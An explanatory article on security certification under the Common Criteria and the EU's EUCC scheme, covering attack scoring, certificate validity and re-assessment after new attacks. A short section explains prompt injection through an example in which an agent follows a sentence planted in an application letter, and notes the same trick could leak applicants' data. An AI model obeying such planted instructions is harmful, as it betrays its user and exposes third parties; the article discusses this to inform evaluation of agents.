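# Re-certification and withdrawal of security evaluations after new attacks

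## What a security certificate states, and for how long

A security certificate is a statement by an independent body that a product met a stated set of security requirements when a laboratory examined it. The most widely recognised rules for issuing such certificates are the Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408). Government agencies from twelve countries, including the United States, Germany, France and Japan, contributed to it. Countries in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) accept one another's certificates. The European Union's own scheme, the EUCC, is based on the same standard and has applied since 27 February 2025.

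A certified product may later be broken by an attack that nobody knew about when it was tested. Someone then has to decide whether to test it again and what to do about its certificate. The decision depends a good deal on what the certificate claimed.

### One chip and three documents

The chip in a bank card or passport holds a secret key, which it uses to prove that the card or passport is genuine. Anyone who gets hold of either can measure the power the chip draws while it calculates and try to work out the key from the measurements. The issuer would like to know whether this would succeed but can seldom find out for itself. The CCRA's *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) gives much the same reason for independent evaluations: many owners of valuable things lack the knowledge, expertise or resources to judge a product's protections, and they do not always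 want to rely on the developer's word.

Before any testing, the developer has to define exactly what the laboratory will test, which the standard calls the target of evaluation. It may be a whole product, part of one, or several products together. The CCRA's examples include an integrated circuit and just the cryptographic co-processor inside one. Nobody may present the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole. *What happens when a certified product changes?*, from the standard's users' forum (CCUF), explains that a certificate for version 1.0 of a product does not apply to version 1.0.1. A chip's certificate therefore covers one version of one circuit, set up as its guidance documents prescribe.

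The developer then writes a security target, the document that contains the actual claim. It lists the assets to protect (here the secret key), the threats to them, and the assumptions about the place where the product will work. It also separates the protections that the product itself provides from those that its surroundings are supposed to provide. The evaluators check only the first group. For a chip, the second group includes the security of the premises where the keys are generated and loaded. If a thief copies the keys there, the card is worthless even if the chip does everything its security target claims.

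The certificate's claim depends on the assumptions, so a buyer who doesn't read them misses part of it. Evaluators take the assumptions as true and do not test them "in any way", in the CCRA's words. However, the standard allows a developer to make assumptions only about the product's surroundings, not its behaviour, and evaluators who review the security target may find an assumption unrealistic for that type of product.

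A developer can write a security target from scratch, but common kinds of product usually have a protection profile to follow, which is a reusable set of requirements for one product category. A well-known one for smart-card chips is the Security IC Platform profile, which has a 2014 certificate number from Germany's federal security office, the BSI. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which amends the EUCC, lists it as a recommended profile. When two chip makers claim conformity with the same profile, a buyer can compare the results, which would be hard if each maker had chosen its own threats.

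### From the developer to the certification body

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), the legal text of the EUCC, sets out who does what in a certification. The applicant, usually the developer, supplies the product and the evidence about it, including source code where the evaluation needs it. An accredited evaluation laboratory (an ITSEF in the regulation) examines and attacks the product and writes its findings into an evaluation technical report. A certification body reviews the report to check that the findings agree with the evidence and that the laboratory applied the methods correctly. It issues the certificate only if neither it nor the laboratory objects. The EUCC does not permit self-assessment by developers.

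The applicant also signs a list of commitments, two of which bear directly on later attacks. The units it sells under the certificate must be "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory tested, and it must stop advertising the product as certified as soon as the certificate expires or the certification body suspends or withdraws it. The first commitment can conflict with good security practice, since a developer who repairs a weakness no longer sells the product that the laboratory examined.

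The certification body publishes a certification report for users together with the certificate. Since the amendment of December 2025, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, must also publish the security target, with sensitive details removed where necessary. The European Commission requires the certification report to cover the assumptions about the product's use and surroundings, and any threats users need to know about that the product's evaluated functions do not counter. It wants this part to be clear enough for a prospective user to decide about the risk.

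One certificate can also build on another. A company that makes a card by putting its own operating system on a certified chip can apply for a certificate for the combination, which the EUCC calls a composite product. The laboratory that tested the chip passes the relevant information to the laboratory that tests the card. This avoids much repeated work, but the card's certificate then depends on the chip's, and a weakness in the chip may affect every card built on it.

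The standard also changes, though more slowly than the attacks. The 2022 edition was the first major revision since 2017. Part 1 is now in its fifth edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), but the European regulation, as amended up to December 2025, still refers to the 2022 edition. Certification bodies under the EUCC may also still issue certificates against the older version 3.1 until the end of 2027.

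### How strong an attacker

A laboratory can report that a chip withstood an attacker of a given strength, but not that it resists every attacker. The certificate gives that strength as an AVA_VAN level from 1 to 5, where AVA_VAN is the standard's label for vulnerability analysis. The level determines how capable an attacker the evaluators imitate and how much they see of the product's insides. The table follows ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security* (2025), a technical specification from the European telecommunications standards body, except for the last column, which follows the EUCC regulation.

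| AVA_VAN level | Attacker the product must withstand | What the evaluators work from | EUCC level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic | The security target, the user guidance, the product, and public information about possible weaknesses | Substantial |
| 2 | Basic | All of that, plus the functional specification, the design and the security architecture | Substantial |
| 3 | Enhanced-basic | All of that, plus a selected part of the implementation (such as source code) and the results of earlier design tests | High |
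| 4 | Moderate | All of that, with the implementation as a whole instead of a selected part | High |
| 5 | High | The same material as at level 4 | High |

Levels 1 and 2 assume the same attacker, but at level 2 the evaluators know far more about where to look. Between levels 4 and 5, the evaluators' material stays the same but the assumed attacker is stronger. The search also becomes more systematic at higher levels, from a survey of known weaknesses at level 1, through a focused analysis at level 3, to what ETSI describes as an advanced methodical analysis at level 5. The names in the second column stand for bands on a points scale that measures the effort an attack takes.

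EU law describes the assurance level "substantial" in terms of attackers with limited skills and resources, and "high" in terms of attackers with significant ones. But "high" starts at AVA_VAN level 3, where the evaluators imitate an attacker only one band above basic, so two products can both be certified as "high" although one was tested against a much weaker attacker. The European Commission requires the label on a certified product to show the AVA_VAN level beside the assurance level, and the AVA_VAN level is the more useful of the two for a buyer. Levels 4 and 5 are open mainly to product types for which Europe has agreed detailed test methods, such as smart cards and similar devices. The chip is a useful example because it belongs to the small group of products that laboratories test hardest.

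The claimed level also limits how far evaluators must test. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) explains that they need not test for weaknesses that only a stronger attacker than the level assumes could exploit. They classify those as residual vulnerabilities. They tend to leave attacks two or more bands above the claimed level out of the analysis altogether. A product may therefore properly pass with known weaknesses, because exploiting them is beyond the assumed attacker's means.

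ETSI warns developers that attackers refine and share their methods, so over time an attack comes to need less expertise or more ordinary equipment. In its example, a system expected to resist an attacker of high potential at release may eventually resist only a basic one. This can happen without any change to the product or the discovery of a new weakness, because a residual vulnerability that was too hard to exploit to matter in the year of the test can become easy to exploit.

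### Two meanings of "valid"

Common Criteria certificates used to stay valid indefinitely unless somebody withdrew them. *Certificate validity* (CCDB, 2021) explains that an ordinary user, purchaser or regulator who came across an old certificate could not estimate whether the product was still fit for use, even though attackers' know-how and the conditions of use might have changed. The CCDB, the CCRA's development board, had by then approved a resolution, effective 1 June 2019, that limits how long a mutually recognised certificate remains valid.

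A certificate records the assurance that a product had reached when the certification body issued it. Because nobody can predict how attack methods will develop, certificates "can only be considered technically valid at their time of issuance". The board holds that there is no usual period for which a product stays resistant, so it did not base the time limit on one.

The five-year limit applies instead to what the CCDB calls administrative validity, which determines how long the certificate appears on the public list of certified products and how long the evaluation evidence must be kept. The board chose five years as the default because it considered this a good balance between the needs of certification bodies and businesses, and it can set another period for products under a particular protection profile. The expiry date must appear on the certificate or in the accompanying report.

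The expiry date on a security certificate does not measure how well a chip resists attack. Suppose a certification body certifies a chip from March 2024 to March 2029, and in June 2025 researchers publish an inexpensive way to extract its key. The publication alone does not change the expiry date, and the chip stays on the list of certified products unless somebody starts a procedure to review or withdraw the certificate. If no attack ever appears, the certificate still expires in March 2029, even though the chip may be exactly as hard to break as it was the month before.

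When a certificate expires, it moves to a list of archived products, and the CCDB writes that nobody can then consider it valid. Archiving does not mean that the product has failed, and neither list shows whether it is still on sale. A holder that wants to stay on the main list can ask for a re-assessment, which checks the unchanged product against the attacks known by then. A good result adds five years.

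There is some tension between the board's complaint, that users cannot tell whether an old certificate still means anything against new attacks, and its remedy, an end date that by its own account has nothing to do with attacks. The likeliest defence, which is an inference because the board does not argue it, is that the date helps indirectly by forcing the holder to choose, every five years, between paying for a reassessment and letting the certificate lapse. Under the old rule, a holder could keep a twenty-year-old certificate without ever facing that choice. Even with the new rule, a certificate can remain validly listed for up to five years while its test is out of date.

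The EUCC makes the default five-year period a legal maximum. The certification body sets the period for each product according to the product's characteristics, and can exceed five years only with prior approval from the national cybersecurity authority.

In the meantime, the CCDB leaves judging the risk to "users and risk owners", which for a bank card means the bank. They should have their own process for deciding whether and where to keep using a certified product. Under the European Commission's regulation, the certificate holder must also follow reports of weaknesses in its product, and the certification body must take account of such reports for the products it has certified. The decision still rests with the bank, which knows how many cards it has issued and what a copied one would cost.

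### The same wish for an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which a language model (a program that produces text in response to text) takes actions through tools such as a browser, an email account or a code runner. Much of what the agent reads comes from strangers. Prompt injection is text that someone puts in that material to make the agent follow their instructions instead of its user's.

In a harmless example, the secretary of a choir asks an agent to read forty applications and write one line about each. One applicant's letter includes a sentence telling any AI system that reads it to finish with a recipe for lemon cake. The agent writes the forty lines and adds a recipe. The model processed the secretary's request and the applicant's letter as the same kind of text, and it followed an instruction in the letter. If the sentence had asked for the other applicants' home addresses, and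 the agent had been able to send email, it would have leaked their data.

A company considering whether to give an agent access to its employees' mailboxes is in much the same position as the bank with its chips. It cannot see inside the model. It can test the agent with a few planted sentences, but it cannot know how its attempts compare with those of a patient attacker, and the seller has a financial interest in calling the agent secure. A certificate in the style of the Common Criteria would state which version was evaluated and how strong an attacker was assumed, and it would be based on a laboratory's findings that a second body had reviewed. If several sellers' products met the same protection profile, the company could compare them.

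The method may not suit such a product. The CCRA cautions that unsuitable evaluation methods or inappropriate products can lead to meaningless results. One reason for care is the way assumptions are treated. The web pages and letters that an agent reads are part of its surroundings, and a developer might try to write into the security target an assumption that the agent will meet only trustworthy text. If the evaluators accepted this assumption, nobody would test it, and the certificate would leave out the threat the company wanted to know about. Competent evaluators ought to reject it as unrealistic for an agent that reads incoming mail, but the company would still do well to check the security target for it.

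## How evaluators find and rate attacks

Evaluators test whether a product withstands an attacker of the claimed strength. They look for weaknesses, try the ones that such an attacker could use, and score each attack by the effort it takes. *CEM:2022* (2022), the evaluation manual for the Common Criteria standard, defines these steps and the scoring scale. Evaluators can use the same scale to rate an attack published after certification.

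### Searching for weaknesses

Evaluators first check that the product is the version named in the security target and is installed as the user guidance prescribes. Then they read what others have published about it. At AVA_VAN.1, the Common Criteria manual mentions mailing lists and security forums. Level 2 adds specialist magazines and research papers, and from level 3 upwards the search should also cover conference proceedings and university theses. The search centres on the product itself at levels 1 and 2, and on the technologies inside it at level 3. A paper about a flaw in a memory chip may never mention an encrypted drive that contains the chip, so evaluators who search only for the drive could easily miss the paper.

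The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security says evaluators at its laboratories should search vulnerability databases for every component they can identify, including components from other suppliers. They report which databases and search terms they used and why they dismissed any results as irrelevant. They check the remaining results by analysis or testing. If the developer argues that a published flaw does not affect its product, they have to verify that the argument is reasonable. They should repeat the search if 30 days or more pass before the last technical observations on the final evaluation report, a strict limit for a certificate that can run for five years.

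Part of this is now compulsory everywhere. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) requires evaluators, from level 2 upwards, to use the developer's list of third-party components when they search. They must also consider specific IT products in the certified product's environment that it depends on.

Published flaws matter most for products such as routers and firewalls, which share much of their software with other products. If a router contains OpenSSL, a free encryption library, an evaluator who knows the version can look up its known flaws in a public database such as CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) and then check whether the router uses the affected part.

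For network devices like these, ND iTC (2025), a group with members from industry, government agencies, test laboratories and universities, has also written a set of compulsory evaluation activities. In one, evaluators trigger every event the device is supposed to log and inspect the records. If they cannot complete an activity successfully, the product fails, except in rare cases where the certification body agrees to change or drop that activity. If they complete them all, ND iTC expects the product to pass. The activities are meant to ensure that two laboratories test two routers in the same way and to the same depth.

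From level 2 upwards, evaluators also study the developer's documents to learn how the product is supposed to protect itself. They consider how an attacker might get round the protection, tamper with it, break it directly by guessing, or learn secrets by monitoring the product while it works. They also consider misuse, for example where incomplete guidance leads an honest owner to leave the product insecure. The power measurements on a bank card's chip are an example of monitoring. According to the Common Criteria manual, an attacker has to be near the product to measure its power, whereas anyone with network access may be able to time its responses.

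How evaluators work through these documents depends on the level. At level 2 they rely on experience and follow no set plan. At level 3 they concentrate on areas of concern, such as an interface so complicated that it probably contains a mistake, although they can't yet name an attack on it. Under the Common Criteria manual, evaluators at levels 4 and 5 should write down in advance which information they will examine and how, and then consider all the design evidence. They might take each interface in the specification in turn and ask what happens when it receives malformed input. Such a plan makes it harder to skip parts of the product that look uninteresting.

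### From a list to a verdict

The search produces a list of potential vulnerabilities. Evaluators may remove any that cannot be exploited in the product's surroundings, but they must record why. The Common Criteria manual gives the example of tampering with a product that only authorised people can reach. An assumption in the security target that the product stands in a locked room can therefore remove a whole group of attacks from the list before any testing starts.

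From level 2 upwards, evaluators rank the possible weaknesses they find in the design documents by how likely each is to exist, how much effort it would take to exploit and how much control it would give an attacker. They then devise penetration tests, usually one for each weakness, and document them in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat them. They can add tests as they learn more about the product.

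Evaluators can sometimes calculate how long an attack would take instead of running it. The Common Criteria manual describes a computer system whose users choose a pass number of four to six digits, all different. Evaluators should assume the worst case, a four-digit number, which leaves at most 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities. An attacker who can enter one guess every ten seconds and is never locked out can try them all in 14 hours.

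A product fails if even one attack within the assumed attacker's means succeeds. Evaluators report every such attack and the residual vulnerabilities. For each, they state where they learned of it, which security requirement it violates, and how much time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment it requires.

### The points

The Common Criteria manual converts those five factors into points.

| Factor | Points |
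|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for a day or less, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight, 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none (the attack is impossible in the intended surroundings) |
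| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time includes everything from suspecting a weakness to carrying out the attack. A proficient person is familiar with how this type of product behaves. An expert also understands the underlying algorithms and hardware, as well as the techniques for devising new attacks. "Multiple experts" applies only when different steps need experts in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography.

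A developer shares restricted knowledge with other companies under a non-disclosure agreement. It keeps sensitive knowledge within particular teams, and only a few individuals have critical knowledge. The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access to the product and how many samples he uses up. Access is easy if he needs less than a day and fewer than ten samples, and difficult if he needs at least a month or at least a hundred samples. Power-analysis tools count as specialised equipment. Bespoke equipment must be specially made, is very expensive, or is available only through controlled distribution.

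The total determines which levels the product can still meet if the attack succeeds.

| Total points | Attack potential needed | AVA_VAN levels the product still meets |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | 1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | 1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | 1 to 5 |

The pass-number attack scores 0 on every factor if the terminals are unguarded, so a system that allowed it would fail at every level. The Common Criteria manual mentions a product that claims level 5 but can be broken by an attack that scores 21 points. It fails because level 5 requires every successful attack to score at least 25, although it could have passed at level 4. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board left all these values unchanged in its October 2025 errata.

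An attacker can often replace one factor with another, for example by buying better equipment to save time. Evaluators then rate the combination with the lower score. They also have to rate the whole attack, so if an experiment reveals a few bytes of a secret key, the score must include the work of finding the rest.

The manual counts motivation as part of attack potential in principle, but evaluators give no points for it, so a thief and an intelligence service that use the same method and equipment get the same score. The developer, or the group that writes a protection profile, has to think about who might want to attack the product when choosing which level to claim.

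### One attack, scored twice

An imaginary encrypted drive unlocks with a PIN and is certified at AVA_VAN.3. During the evaluation, an expert at the laboratory finds that the drive's power consumption reveals its key. To develop the attack, she needs just under a month, eight drives to practise on, power-analysis equipment and a circuit diagram that the maker supplies only under a non-disclosure agreement. Extracting the key from a stolen drive then takes a few hours.

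Two years later, somebody publishes a program that controls the measurements and calculates the key, with a manual that explains where to attach the probes. A proficient person can now learn the method and break a drive within a week. The attacker no longer needs the circuit diagram, because the manual contains everything he needs from it. He still has to buy the measuring equipment and get a drive.

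| Factor | At certification | After the tool appears |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one month: 4 | Up to one week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 18 (moderate) | 9 (basic) |
| AVA_VAN levels still met | 1 to 3 | None |

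At certification, the weakness counts as a residual vulnerability. The drive has to withstand an attacker of enhanced-basic potential, which ends at 13 points, and this attack is rated at 18 points, so the drive passes even though the laboratory knows the attack works. After the tool appears, the same weakness would make the drive fail at every level. The weakness and its consequences for the owner are the same in both columns, and only the number of people who can exploit it has changed.

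The drive nevertheless remains certified at level 3 until someone starts the procedure that reopens the rating.

The product's surroundings could still prevent the attack. Suppose the attack took two weeks of continuous access and the drive replaced its key every week. The key would always change before an attacker could finish, so evaluators would rate the window of opportunity as "none" and treat the attack as impossible. The Common Criteria manual uses almost this example, but it also warns against relying on limited access when attackers can reach a product over a network or when nobody knows where the product will be used, as is the case for most portable products.

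The evaluation report may not help much when a tool appears. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security requires laboratories to report residual vulnerabilities only from the band directly above the claimed level. For the drive at level 3 this is the moderate band, so the report would include the 18-point attack. If the maker had claimed level 2, the attack would have been two bands up and the laboratory could have left it out. The tool would defeat both certificates, but at level 2 the certification body might have no record of the weakness. The rule saves laboratories from describing attacks that seem far out of reach, but the drive example shows that a single publication can lower the rating of an attack two bands above the claimed level enough to defeat the certificate.

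### Special rules for smart cards

The general table would not be enough for a laboratory rating a real bank-card chip at level 5. The Common Criteria manual allows an evaluation authority to prescribe another calculation method and acknowledges that the values may need adjusting for particular technologies. The authority may also give evaluators a list of weaknesses typical of the product type.

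Smart cards have their own rules of this kind. The European Commission's "Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices", now in version 2 and part of the EUCC, covers levels 4 and 5. A companion document covers hardware devices with security boxes, such as payment terminals.

The Commission updates such documents to keep up with technology and threats. Version 2 applies to certifications that began on or after 29 December 2025, including re-evaluations and re-assessments. To avoid disrupting evaluations in progress, the Commission lets laboratories finish earlier ones under the previous version. Laboratories may therefore have evaluated two chips certified in the same month under different versions, and a buyer who compares them should check which version each laboratory used.

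For specialised products, a shared catalogue of attacks has an advantage over a search of public databases. Laboratories that specialise in attacking chips know methods that are not described in public forums, and a catalogue lets a new evaluator start from their experience. There is a good reason to keep a detailed catalogue confidential, since thieves could use it to break the cards in people's wallets. But outsiders then cannot check whether the laboratory tried a particular attack, and they have to trust the certification body's review.

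### How far to trust a rating

An evaluation can only include attacks that somebody thought of. The Common Criteria manual describes how an evaluator reading a design may suddenly remember a weakness in a similar product, and states that this approach depends on the evaluator's knowledge and that nobody can reproduce it as a method. Compulsory activities and catalogues make the work more consistent, but they go out of date. ND iTC released version 4.0 of its activities almost two years after the previous version. An attack that became known in between would have had no activity of its own, although evaluators could still have found it in their general search.

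The Common Criteria manual excludes from the analysis direct attacks that exploit a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm itself, rather than a mistake in how the product uses it. Evaluators check elsewhere in the evaluation that the developer has implemented the algorithm correctly. If someone later broke the algorithm, every product that relied on it could be vulnerable, even though the laboratories had evaluated them properly.

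The scores also involve a good deal of judgement. Evaluators often estimate how long an attack would take instead of carrying it out in full. The Common Criteria manual describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and encourages evaluators to choose a value between two entries when a case falls near a boundary. Nobody can estimate attack times to within a day, yet a difference of one day can decide the verdict. With the published tool, the attack on the drive scored 9 because it took no more than a week. If an evaluator thought that a proficient person would need eight days, the time would score 2 instead of 1, the total would be 10, and a drive certified at level 1 or 2 would keep its rating.

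Adding up points for each attack separately can also make a product look stronger than it is. The manual warns that several weaknesses that are hard to exploit individually may be much easier to exploit together, since exploiting one can make another accessible. Evaluators may depart from the basic scores to account for circumstances the tables do not cover, if they justify doing so. This seems sensible, but it makes the result depend even more on the evaluator.

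The scale is still useful. The gap between an 18-point attack and a 9-point attack is too large to come from differences in judgment alone, and evaluators have to say which factors account for it. A certification body that doubts a rating can ask about each factor separately, which would be much harder if the laboratory had only called the attack "difficult". But a product that passes by one or two points deserves less confidence than its certified level suggests.

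### Attackers with AI tools

The Common Criteria tables have no entry for attackers who use AI, so evaluators have to infer the effect on a rating from the five factors, most obviously time and expertise. An AI assistant that explains the measurements and writes the analysis program might let a proficient person do work that used to require an expert.

Suppose this happens with the drive before anyone has published a tool. Expertise falls from 6 points to 3. If the assistant also cuts the work from a month to two weeks, time falls from 4 to 2. The total drops from 18 to 13, and the drive no longer meets level 3. It still meets levels 1 and 2, so the effect is smaller than that of the published tool. But it would be harder to notice, because the certificate holder can read about a published tool, while a general improvement in AI assistants produces no report about this drive.

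Other products would lose much less. An attack that needs sensitive design information (7 points), bespoke equipment (7) and moderate access (4) scores 18 points before time and expertise are counted. Even if an AI assistant reduced the points for time and expertise to zero, the attack would still need moderate potential and the product would still meet level 3. To find the certificates that AI tools threaten most, a certification body could therefore start with residual vulnerabilities whose points come mainly from time and expertise. This would be an imperfect guide, because an assistant might also help an attacker reconstruct confidential design details from the product itself.

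How to score the assistant as equipment is less clear. Under the manual's definitions, a service that anyone can subscribe to looks like standard equipment, which adds no points. A model that its developer supplies only to selected customers looks more like bespoke equipment, because that category includes equipment with controlled distribution. If so, the same attack's score could fall by up to 7 points when the developer opened the model to the public.

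The Common Criteria manual gives some support to the view that evaluators should rate the expertise of the person who has the assistant, without counting the knowledge the assistant supplies. The manual's levels of expertise describe persons, and it notes that people sometimes create and freely distribute attack tools that others can use with little expertise. One might object that expertise should stay at 6 points because the attack still requires expert knowledge, wherever it comes from.

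They would still need evidence that the assistant makes enough of a difference. A demonstration by an expert would prove little, since the expert might have succeeded without it. A better test would compare how many proficient people complete the same task with and without the assistant, and how long they take. Laboratories could also use the same assistants to search for weaknesses, and would then at least have a realistic figure for the time needed to find any attack they discovered.

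## Maintenance, re-evaluation and re-assessment

An attack's score stays the same as on the day of the test until somebody has the product examined again. The CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), version 2.2 of the rules that CCRA members share, describes maintenance, re-evaluation and re-assessment as three ways to update a certificate or extend it to a new version of the product. Only the last two include a new review of attacks.

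The rules are meant to save work, so all three procedures reuse earlier results that still apply. For example, a laboratory need not re-examine a design when the developer has only corrected a typing error in the manual. A country may demand more than the rules require.

| | Maintenance | Re-evaluation | Re-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A change with little or no effect on assurance | A change that may affect assurance | New or improved attacks on an unchanged product |
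| Who asks | The developer | The developer | The certificate holder |
| What they submit | An impact analysis report | Evidence about the changed product; an impact analysis report is optional | A request and, if available, evidence that the development environment still meets its requirements |
| Who tests what | The developer tests its own changes; a laboratory checks only changes to the development environment | A laboratory examines the changed product | The original laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis, with penetration tests where necessary |
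| What becomes public | A maintenance report and a new entry under the existing certificate | A new certificate and certification report | A re-assessment report, if the holder wishes |

### Maintenance

In the impact analysis report, the developer describes each change, lists the evidence it affects and argues that the changes have not reduced the product's assurance. The developer must submit the report to the certification body that issued the original certificate. If the certification body agrees that the changes are minor, it adds the new version to its list of certified products and publishes a maintenance report. The developer may have confidential details removed from the maintenance report. Only the developer and the certification body see the full analysis.

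No laboratory examines the changed product itself. If the developer has changed its development environment (the premises, tools and procedures it uses to make and deliver the product), a laboratory checks the affected parts in what the CCDB calls a subset evaluation. Otherwise the decision relies on the developer's account. The CCDB states in its rules that it assumes certification bodies have "an appropriate level of trust in the developer" and in the evidence it supplies.

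Maintenance gives no assurance against attacks discovered since certification. The CCDB states explicitly that the process considers only the developer's changes, not new attacks. If a chip is certified in March 2024 and its maker renames it two years later, the maintenance report will be dated 2026, although the laboratory tested the chip only against attacks known in early 2024. A buyer who looks at the newest document on the list could easily mistake its date for the test date.

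Version 2.2 limited the problem by generally allowing maintenance for only two years after certification. The CCDB's *保証継続* (2024), the official Japanese translation of version 3.1, records that version 3.0 extended this period to the expiry date of the original certificate. A developer can therefore keep adding versions for five years based on one vulnerability analysis, provided that each change is minor and the changes together do not amount to a major one. The certification body can still choose to require a re-evaluation because too much time has passed.

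One argument for the longer period is that, under the old limit, a developer who wanted to correct something harmless in the third year had to pay for a re-evaluation or leave the certified version as it was. Version 3.1 also lets a developer use maintenance to add the standard's requirements for handling reported flaws (flaw remediation) to an existing certificate, once a laboratory has checked the developer's new procedures.

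### Minor and major changes

Whether a change counts as minor or major depends on its effect on assurance. According to the CCDB, a change affecting many parts of a product might have no effect on assurance, while a change to one small part might have a large effect. The CCDB gives examples because it considers a fixed method for classifying changes impossible.

Correcting the grammar of a specification or renaming the product is usually a minor change. Changing the product's claimed security functions is major, and several minor changes can together amount to a major one. A developer may change more without a new test if the laboratory examined less of the product. For a product certified at EAL1, the lowest of the standard's assurance packages, the CCDB treats even a change to the source code as minor, because it does not affect the evidence used in the evaluation.

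The Joint Interpretation Library's *Assurance Continuity* (2017), part of a collection of European guidance on applying the standard, works through examples for smart cards. It recommends testing for side channels, such as power consumption that reveals a key. It also recommends fault injection, in which the evaluator disturbs the chip, for instance with a voltage spike, to make it miscalculate.

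| Change | Class | New penetration tests |
|---|---|---|
| Moving code within the same memory | Minor, if the analysis finds no side effects | None |
| Moving an application to a different memory without changing its code | Major | A small set, which experience with similar products may make unnecessary |
| Changing how the card checks a PIN | Major | Side channels, fault injection and any others needed |
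| Longer RSA keys in the cryptographic library | Major | Verification tests may be enough |
| Moving production to another factory | Usually major | A small set for side channels and fault injection |
| Making the same circuit with a finer manufacturing process | Major | Full testing |

Lengthening the card's RSA key can require testing, even though a longer key is normally harder to break. The card mixes random values into its calculations to hide the key from anyone measuring them, and a longer key might make this protection less effective. The same change can be minor or major depending on the circumstances. A functional change to the chip's bootloader, the program that loads its other software, is minor if the bootloader runs only in secure premises and the maker permanently blocks it before delivery. The change is major if the bootloader remains available without adequate protection.

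The amendment of December 2025 gave the EUCC its own definitions of minor and major changes. The European Commission describes a minor change as one that "does not adversely impact the assurance expressed in the EUCC certificate", and a major change as one that may do so. A change whose effect is uncertain is therefore treated as major unless the developer convinces the certification body that it does no harm. ENISA's *Guidelines on assurance continuity* (2025), published the same month, give practical examples of changes in each class.

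### Re-assessment step by step

Re-assessment is the newest of the three procedures. In 2017 the Joint Interpretation Library still treated re-evaluation as the only way to gain assurance against newly discovered attacks. Version 2.2 of the CCRA rules added re-assessment for products that have not changed.

The holder can request re-assessment either once, after a particular discovery, or at regular intervals. It need not submit an impact analysis report, since there are no changes to analyse, but it should show that the development environment still meets the original requirements. If it cannot, the laboratory has to examine the environment as well.

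The laboratory that did the original evaluation starts with its old list of potential vulnerabilities. It rates the attacks again and may run penetration tests on weaknesses it had previously classified as residual. For the encrypted drive whose key leaks through its power consumption, the laboratory would now reduce the attack's score from 18 points to 9 to account for the published program.

It then repeats its search at the level originally claimed, looking for attacks it did not consider the first time. A product certified at level 3 therefore does not undergo a level 5 analysis merely because attackers have improved.

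A re-assessment uses the original security target, so nobody can add a threat or remove an assumption. If the security target for a bank's encryption device assumes a guarded room, a cheap new attack that involves opening the case would probably not count against it, even if banks had since begun to install the device in unguarded branches. This restriction is reasonable if the purpose is to find out whether the original claim still holds, but it means a product can pass its re-assessment even though the way people use it has become dangerous.

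Version 3.1 adds that a re-assessment may need to consider changes to the user guidance. This could be important because new instructions can sometimes block an attack without any change to the product. But the Joint Interpretation Library classifies a change to a mandatory security recommendation as major, and the CCDB does not explain how much the guidance may change before the holder needs a re-evaluation instead.

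At the end of a re-assessment, the laboratory writes a new evaluation technical report for the certification body, which issues the re-assessment report. The re-assessment report identifies the product version, the guidance that applies and the AVA_VAN level reached. It does not have to describe any attack, so a certificate holder can publish it without helping attackers.

Some national schemes do not present re-assessment as a separate service. *Assurance Continuity* (2025), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, bases its procedures on version 3.1 but names only re-evaluation and maintenance. A Swedish certificate holder might still obtain the same test through a re-evaluation, since the CCDB regards re-assessment as a special case of it.

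### What happens to the certificate

Under the CCRA rules, the consequences of a re-assessment depend on the result and on whether the certificate holder lets the certification body publish the report. A positive result means the product still reaches the AVA_VAN level in its security target.

| Result | Report published | Report not published |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The certificate's validity is extended | No change |
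| Negative | The expiry date stays the same, and the AVA_VAN level that the product now reaches must be made public | The certificate is no longer valid and moves to the archive |

Version 3.1, issued in February 2024, keeps all four outcomes. The CCDB gives no reasons for them, but they encourage holders to publish any result, because holders must publish a good result to gain more time and a bad one to keep the certificate at all. If holders could hide bad results without penalty, some products would stay on the list even though their makers knew they were weaker than certified.

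A published negative result leaves a product with a certificate for a higher level than it now reaches. Suppose a chip holds a certificate at level 5 and a new attack on it scores 22 points. The chip now reaches only level 4, but its level 5 certificate remains valid until the original expiry date. This misleads buyers who see only the certificate. Those who also read the re-assessment report learn exactly what the chip can still withstand, which is more than they would learn from a notice of withdrawal.

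The table also has no separate rule for a product that no longer reaches any level. The encrypted drive, whose attack is rated at 9 points, would fail even at level 1. Read literally, the CCRA rules would leave its certificate valid until the expiry date as long as its maker published the result. A national scheme may set stricter requirements, and it probably should for a case like this.

The EUCC is stricter. Under its general article on reviews, the certification body can confirm a certificate, withdraw it, or withdraw it and issue a new one with either the same scope and a longer validity or a different scope. The original regulation did not specify which option applied to which re-assessment result. Since the European Commission's amendment of December 2025, a product that passes re-assessment either keeps its certificate or receives a new one with a later expiry date. If the product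 fails, the certification body must withdraw the certificate but may issue a new one with a different scope.

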